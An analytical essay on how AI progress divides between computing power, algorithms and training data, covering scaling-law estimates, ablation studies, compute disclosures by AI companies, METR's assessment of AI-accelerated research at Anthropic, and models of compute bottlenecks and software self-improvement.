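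The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. If the new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token, so 0.91 becomes 1.01. Such a change would hide real progress in 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden. It would not produce a fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

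The test text is another weak point because it is small, according to OpenAI, and consists of one company's code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 546 domains because a single score hides differences between domains. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on history or law. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from this kind of adjustment.

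If the break is real, abilities should also have improved faster, yet neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of progress.

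Suppose an index rises by ten points a year. In 2024 and 2025, two points come from lower loss and eight from better use of tokens. In 2026, eight come from lower loss and two from better use of tokens, so the index rises at the same rate even though loss falls much faster. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a note that has had less review than its reports. The WeirdML result fits this explanation loosely, since that test limits the number of attempts and did not show the 2024 acceleration.

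Trends at individual companies also complicate the idea of a general acceleration. According to a late-2026 comment in another LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning would explain both speedups if it simply reached Anthropic later, though many people credit the second to AI agents that help with research.

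OpenAI's chart has dates along its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see training FLOP there instead. Loss can fall over time because of larger runs, better methods or better data, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the compute figures.

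## Dividing the credit among computing power, algorithms and data

To divide the credit for AI progress, researchers express better methods in the same unit as bigger computers. If a new method reaches a given result with a third of the compute, it is worth as much as tripling the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is three. Effective compute combines the two:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

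This is the amount of compute that the old methods would have needed for the same result. Suppose physical compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold. The new model is then as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 12 times the compute. As with spending and cheaper chips, the shares come from logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 12} \approx 56\% \text{ (compute)}, \qquad \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 12} \approx 44\% \text{ (efficiency)}$$

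A 56% share for compute means that, without new methods, compute growing at the same rate would have taken about 21 months to produce that year's progress. At these rates, the shares are the same over any period. In five years, compute grows 1,024-fold and efficiency 243-fold, and compute's share is still 56%.

The calculation assumes that a new method brings the same gain at every scale, but the gains from merge sort and from some of the most important methods in AI vary with scale.

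The labels "computing power" and "algorithms" are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as algorithmic progress, so a developer who finds better text appears to have better algorithms. The compute factor also includes a lot of engineering. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, explains that chips become harder to use fully as they get faster and work in larger groups. If engineers spend a year just keeping their chips at the same fraction of peak speed, an outsider who sees only that the company trained a bigger model will attribute the gain to the chips.

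### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing the same amount of compute to achieve more in later years. Efficiency doubled about every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000-fold, or 4.3 factors of ten. Physical compute grew by seven factors of ten, so its share of the combined growth was 7/11.3, or about 62%.

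The method has the same weakness as the regressions on weather forecasts, because models with more compute also tended to have better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT that correcting for this might reduce the efficiency gain about tenfold. Even that correction would raise compute's share only from 62% to 68%, because logarithmic shares are fairly robust to such errors, at least over a period as long as a decade.

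The 2024 estimate measures how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used test results, which also reflect what models learn after pretraining. Few tests are useful for long, because old models fail all the questions and new ones soon answer nearly all of them. The team therefore put models and tests on one scale by fitting this formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 tests:

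$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty and *s* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, GPT-4.5's is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the highest estimate has risen by about 0.55 a year.

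With this scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute, this estimate gives compute 47% of the credit.

Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth about ten times the pretraining compute. These models do better on tests partly because they use more inference compute, which a calculation based on training compute leaves out. Some of the sixfold gain credited to algorithms therefore comes from extra computation.

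The figures are much higher when they measure how quickly other developers catch up with the frontier. According to one December 2025 estimate, the compute needed to match an existing frontier model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Taken at face value, this would cut compute's share to between 28% and 37%.

Critics replied that the result depends mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field think the developers of these models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose a developer uses five times as much compute as the best methods of the day require, and those methods improve sixfold over the next year. An efficient rival can then match the model with a thirtieth of its compute, so the measured gain is 30-fold rather than sixfold.

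If the critics are right, the higher figure is still useful for estimating how soon a capability becomes cheap after someone first reaches it at great expense. But it is the wrong figure for dividing credit at the frontier, because the fivefold waste in the example can be removed only once, and removing it doesn't indicate how much progress to expect the following year.

### Methods that gain from scale

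Statistical estimates don't identify the methods behind the gain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them with ablation experiments, in which researchers undo one improvement in a modern network and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. The parts they tested included the rule each unit applies to its inputs, how the network represents word order, and the optimizer, which sets how much to change each weight.

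Most of the gains were less than twofold. Multiplying them together with the gain from the switch to transformers gives a predicted total gain of 21.7 times, but a network with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older type. Two improvements may solve the same problem, such as unstable training, in which case the second adds little.

The team could not test every improvement. Estimates from other papers add about twofold for mixture-of-experts models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total is only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000-fold.

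The most likely explanation is that the experiments were too small to reveal the largest gains. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

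A little algebra shows how the advantage can keep growing. Let the avoidable loss be *aC*^(−α) for the LSTM and *bC*^(−β) for the transformer, where *C* is compute and β is larger than α. If the transformer matches the LSTM with *C*/*f* operations, then

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The compute-equivalent gain *f* varies as a power of compute. If α were two thirds of β, for example, *f* would grow as the cube root of compute, so the transformer's advantage would rise tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. If α and β were equal, *f* would be constant. The team found a roughly constant *f* when it undid four improvements made to transformers since 2017, so these improvements appear to help small and large models by about the same factor.

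The gain from correcting the 2020 scaling recipe, which trained large networks on too little text, also grows with the computing budget. The recipe was nearly right for the small networks on which Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but it became more wasteful as budgets grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is one reason the mistake lasted until 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, and reconstructed the gain since the LSTM:

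| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| From LSTMs to transformers with the 2020 recipe | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 recipe to the 2022 recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still below 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. This gap might come from better data, methods the team did not study, or errors in the curves.

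Some of the credit given to algorithms belongs to compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute even if no one invents anything new. At the compute levels of 2017, when it appeared, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. By 2023 the advantage was several hundredfold, mostly because developers were training larger models. A developer who had kept training with 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold from all the new methods, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law provides in ten years.

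The transformer still deserves considerable credit, because larger computers would have achieved much less with LSTMs, whose loss falls more slowly as compute grows. But much of the apparently steady gain in efficiency over time may come from two changes and steadily growing budgets, rather than from a steady stream of discoveries.

### Limits of the extrapolation

The transformer's 352-fold advantage is a long extrapolation. The fitted curves begin at 10^16 operations, and 1.3 × 10^22 is about a million times as much, so small errors in the exponents matter. A millionfold increase in compute multiplies *f* by 100 if *f* grows as the cube root of compute, but by only 32 if it grows as the fourth root.

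Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. This check allows for errors in the slope, but it doesn't establish that the same curve continues for models thousands of times larger than any they trained.

The comparison may also underrate the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Something similar happened with optimizers, when a study found settings that let stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimizer, train transformers nearly as well as Adam. Researchers had long thought the simpler method was much worse.

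The share for the 2022 recipe assumes that developers followed the published advice of 2020 and then that of 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became important.

The direction of the main result is still believable. An earlier study of speech models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. The 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels is also close to the 60-fold advantage that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated statistically for the same change. I would put much less weight on the exact figure of 88%.

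### Better text or better networks

Some large differences in efficiency have no obvious algorithmic cause. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in a forum debate, compares DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matches their scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute. It does this despite using the outdated 2020 recipe, and its developers described no method that would clearly explain the result. One possible explanation is that the models learned from different text.

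Patel and Han tested the effect of training text directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using up to 10^19 operations. Because losses on different training texts are hard to compare fairly, they scored the models on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

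At 10^19 operations, better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for 66% of the combined gain and recipes for 34%. The two hardly interacted, and a formula that added the effect of the data to the effect of the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The training text changed considerably. OpenWebText, the collection for 2019, had about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, a later collection, draws on far more of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

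The two gains multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is much slower than sixfold a year, and also slower than the doubling every eight months before 2023. Scale-dependent methods would explain part of the difference, because 10^19 operations is very little by current standards. The comparison also starts after the switch to transformers and leaves out reinforcement learning.

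Choosing text carefully might matter less for large models, which have room for nearly everything. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that developers must repeat it many times, which works less well than using more, lower-quality text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

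Patel and Han also warn against treating the 3.7-fold figure as the value of all work on models. Much of that work keeps training stable on huge numbers of chips or stops the network from running out of memory. Those problems barely arise at 10^19 operations, so solving them looks worthless at that scale, but a run of 10^26 operations might fail without the solutions. The experiment is good evidence that better text drove much of the progress in small models, but only weak evidence about how to divide the credit at the frontier.

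### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two Anthropic co-founders who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, gave algorithms the most credit. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some of these advanced the frontier.

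According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

Kaplan and McCandlish know far more about these models than any outsider. The disclosure also has a downside for their company. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations to define frontier models, and since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

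But they did not publish the compute used for each model, so outsiders cannot calculate a share. The calculation would require the compute used for an older and a newer frontier model, and an estimate of how much the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of frontier models, writes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

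Nesov also says that one of the Opus models may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. This technique, called distillation, lets a small model acquire some of a large model's ability with relatively little compute. The small model then looks very efficient because its training total leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

A company can need a lot of compute even if a training run is small. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI describes a compute budget growing almost as fast as the industry's largest training runs. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 mentions experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as reasons for needing it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute contributes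 to algorithmic progress.

### Estimates that rely on guesses

Outside researchers need figures for training compute to estimate algorithmic efficiency, and AI companies mostly keep these secret. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI may estimate it from the hardware used and how long it ran, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

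Other figures are closer to guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculating that Mythos took around 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and lowered his estimate after the disclosure.

An overestimate of compute turns directly into an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose an older model took 3 × 10^25 operations, and its methods would have needed 9 × 10^26 to match a new model. Effective compute has grown 30-fold. The split depends on how much compute the new model really used:

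| | If it used 3 × 10^26 | If it used 10^26 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Growth in physical compute | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Growth in efficiency | 3 times | 9 times |
| Compute's share | 68% | 35% |

A threefold error in estimating compute is easy to make when a model's details are secret, and over a short period it reverses the conclusion about where the credit belongs. The same error would hardly matter over a decade in which compute grows ten-million-fold. The long-run estimates are therefore more reliable than those for the past year or two, although the recent ones attract more attention.

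The error partly cancels if outsiders have been overestimating Anthropic's compute for years, because only the growth in compute between two models matters. There is some evidence that they have. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reported a correction from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The error does not cancel in this way when estimates compare different companies. If the data overstate Claude's compute but give a competitor's correctly, Anthropic looks less efficient than it is.

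Compute's 47% share, calculated from fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, is thus only a rough figure for the industry. Compute's share in Anthropic's individual training runs may well be lower. The disclosure is not evidence about the years from 2012 to 2023, when compute grew enormously and researchers published many more of the figures.

### Why there is no single correct share

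Even perfect measurements would leave open how to credit the joint gain from more compute and better methods.

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues show how much this matters. The new methods are worth about 20-fold at 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, and the increase in physical compute between those levels is 1.3-million-fold. Altogether, effective compute grows about 4.4-billion-fold. There are two ways to get there:

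| Order of changes | Credited to compute | Credited to methods | Compute's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compute grows, then methods improve | 1.3 million times | 3,360 times | 63% |
| Methods improve, then compute grows | 220 million times | 20 times | 87% |

The rows differ only in which input gets credit for raising the value of the methods from 20-fold to 3,360-fold. Averaging the results of the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives compute 75% of the credit. Averaging treats both inputs alike, which is useful if people have to agree on a number, but no experiment could show that 75% is more accurate than 63% or 87%.

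The ambiguity is smaller over short periods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead used its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, making the gain 2.5-fold. Compute's share is 48% by the first calculation and 60% by the second.

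Davidson guesses that AI companies compare successive models in this way every few months. If so, scale-dependent methods inflate their figures only slightly. He wants to know whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms with a fixed supply of chips, so he needs the gain at a fixed scale. An investor who wants to predict what next year's larger training run will achieve needs the gain at the new scale.

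The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference method. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. The 63% figure is correct, but a developer already using transformers gets none of that growth.

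Data makes the division harder still, because developers increasingly produce it with computers. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic text, and this text lets it train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. If one counts only the final training run, the data has doubled the company's efficiency. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the computation that produced the text also counts as training compute, so the total is 10^26 operations and there is no gain in efficiency.

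## Whether a shortage of computing power holds AI developers back

A shortage of chips can be the main limit on an AI company's progress today even if most of its past progress came from better algorithms. Nobody has tested for such a shortage directly by doubling a laboratory's chips and changing nothing else, so the evidence comes from economic models, a few disclosures by AI companies, and China, where developers can't buy all the chips they want.

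### Ideas and experiments

Researchers can rarely tell by thinking alone whether a change to a neural network will improve it, so they train networks with and without the change. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a division of work in which people think of ideas and write the code to test them, and experiment compute runs the tests. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and they also have to supply experiments worth running.

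Suppose that one idea in 20 works, that a test takes 1,000 chips for a day, and that a laboratory has 10,000 chips. It can run ten tests a day, so it finds an improvement every two days on average. Hiring more people adds ideas to the queue but doesn't increase the number of tests the chips can run. The new staff help only if they choose better ideas or find ways to test them with less computing power.

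Small experiments, however, can miss improvements that matter only in larger models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three well-known improvements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Another, multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model needs. It gave no gain in training at this size but became important later, when models had grown so large that memory was scarce. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would have had little reason to keep it.

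Josephson also reports an objection by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, that laboratories may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few experiments reach frontier scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have been a great deal of compute a few years ago. If he is right, useful experiments need more compute as the largest models grow.

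Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two inputs combine:

$$S \propto L^{0.55}\,E^{0.45}$$

Here *S* is the speed of software progress, *L* is research labour and *E* is experiment compute. Doubling labour alone multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling experiment compute alone multiplies it by 1.37, and doubling both exactly doubles it. A laboratory that increased only one of the two would need 3.5 times as much labour or 4.7 times as much experiment compute to double its speed of progress.

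The exponents are guesses, and the formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution at one. With that elasticity, extra labour keeps helping for ever, though less and less. A more general formula lets the elasticity, σ, take other values:

$$S \propto \left(0.55\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.45\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour grows and experiment compute stays the same:

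| Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (like bicycle frames and wheels) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 380 |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power hardly matters for a laboratory that doubles its staff, unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal if AI systems can do the work of a thousand times as many researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would make progress only 2.2 times as fast, and computing power would limit progress almost from the start.

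### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computation can replace researchers, companies should have responded by using a lot more of it per employee. The regression is

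$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The slope came out at 2.58, so compute and labour appear to be close substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. They did this because realistic experiments have to grow with frontier models, so ten times the compute may allow no more experiments than before. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

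Both estimates rest on 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it equalled a third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation, so the data can't show how companies trade off experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

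The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the two inputs complements. Restricting the data to 2020 and later gave 1.49, with a margin of error that included one, the boundary between substitutes and complements. Their work makes clear what evidence is needed, but data from four companies, most of it estimated, isn't enough to settle the question.

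### What slower growth in compute would delay

In separate work, Whitfill and colleagues asked how much later AI would manage long tasks if compute grew more slowly. They used METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers' use of compute also grew exponentially.

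Their model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, improves through experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. That rate can stay constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. The growth of the time horizon then depends only on the growth of training compute and experiment compute, and if both grow half as fast, the time horizon does too.

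Slower growth in compute can delay AI progress by years. To go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work (about 167 hours), the length of task AI can complete must double 7.4 times. This takes 4.3 years if each doubling takes seven months and 8.6 years if each takes fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its spending, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. They estimate that AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI would reach that milestone later even on the old trend, so more of the progress towards it would fall in the period of slower growth.

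As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, which would make the real returns to compute lower than they assumed in their model.

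This check concerns training compute. It doesn't test whether experiment compute limits the discovery of new methods, because the main model leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they are, in effect, assuming compute is the bottleneck and working out what would follow. When they add labour in an appendix, the slowdown in compute growth has its full effect only if labour growth slows too. If AI agents do more and more of the research, the delays would be shorter than forecast.

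### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI agents may already be doing so. The closest look inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, training compute and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

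According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

The estimate of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

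Outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the best available evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments holds a leading developer back.

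If experiment compute did not grow any faster, AI must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from the overall figure in two steps. The first step can use the industry's growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute and sixfold for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, a normal year's progress is

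$$\ln 5 + \ln 6 \approx 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4$$

Doubling the total of 3.4 gives 6.8. Training compute still contributes 1.6, so efficiency has to contribute 5.2 instead of 1.8, which is 2.9 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Cotra then treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, which makes progress proportional to the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra thinks the true multiple of labour may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated about 12, which is consistent with this, although people can misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

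Tadepalli thinks this account leaves out something important. A company whose researchers suddenly have three times as many ideas ready to test has a strong reason to give them three times as much experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, progress then becomes

$$3^{0.55} \times 3^{0.45} = 3$$

times as fast, and researchers need to be only three times as productive for that, where Cotra's square root requires nine times. On a logarithmic scale, labour earns 55% of the credit and experiment compute 45%. Applied to the 80% that METR credits to AI, the split gives 44% to AI's contribution to research labour and 36% to experiment compute. METR's finding about training compute leaves this possibility open, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

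Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do. You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, so Anthropic had more chips to allocate. But that spending also covers training and serving customers. Steady fourfold growth also wouldn't explain an acceleration, which requires experiment compute to have grown faster than before.

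The equal scaling also assumes that each additional chip for experiments costs no more than the last. A company short of chips must take them from training runs or paying customers, and it gives up more with each chip it moves. In that case, experiment compute would have grown less than researchers' productivity, and AI should be credited with more than 44%.

METR and Tadepalli disagree partly about what it means to credit AI with a gain. If AI made researchers more productive and the company bought more chips as a result, AI was the first cause of the whole gain, even though chips account for a large share of it. METR and Tadepalli could therefore agree on every fact and still report 80% and 44%. Tadepalli's question is more useful to anyone who wants to slow AI research, because rules that limit experiment compute would slow the work even if AI was the reason the company wanted the chips.

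OpenAI has published figures that bear on this more directly. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens in November as in July. Lines of code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

This would fit a situation in which AI agents were writing plenty of code but chips to test it were scarce. It would also fit if researchers were running larger experiments, or if much of the new code had little to do with research. Grendel1209 concludes instead that AI assistance speeds up research less than METR thinks. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar speed-up should be visible at OpenAI.

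nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and simply reached Anthropic a year later would leave little for AI assistance to explain. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to help much with research. If agents had sped up Anthropic's research on top of the gain from reinforcement learning, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it is moving only about twice as fast.

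The lower figure for all developers fits this account. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so for OpenAI it already included most of the faster progress, which makes the measured acceleration across the industry smaller. METR itself thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, but it disagrees with nostalgebraist about why the pace stayed high through 2026. The evidence for METR's view is in the redacted part.

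Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute. Even if total training compute grew no faster than before, moving more of it from pretraining to reinforcement learning could have sped up progress. So even if AI research assistants contributed less to that progress, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, Anthropic could still have been short of chips.

### Whether software could speed itself up on fixed hardware

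The speed-up raises the question of how far AI could improve itself if the supply of chips stopped growing. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and those systems find still better algorithms. If each round of improvement is faster than the last, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

The model of research used for the time horizon can describe this too, with total research effort in place of experiment compute. The important quantity is *r* = λ/β, the number of times that efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research and experiments need no compute. Then research effort grows in step with efficiency, and

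$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If *r* is greater than one, λ exceeds β and growth keeps accelerating. With β = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 16% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, the formula would imply infinitely many doublings within about three years, so it must stop holding before then. With *r* = 0.5 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and growth slows toward zero.

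The need for compute to run experiments makes an explosion harder to achieve. Greenblatt's formula raises labour to the power 0.55, and experiment compute can't grow on fixed hardware. The condition for an explosion therefore becomes 0.55*r* > 1, or *r* greater than about 1.8.

If labour and experiments are complements, even that isn't enough, because research effort has a ceiling. An explosion could then happen only if each percentage improvement made the next easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers working at a constant rate could have set off an explosion by themselves.

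*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for running AI researchers and for training better models as further possible bottlenecks, along with human labour for research that AI can't do. When the number of chips is fixed, these uses of compute compete, because a chip running an AI researcher can't also run that researcher's experiment. Some theoretical work leaves out compute shortages. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, models how AI takes over research tasks from people and says that its conditions do not cover shortages of training or experiment compute.

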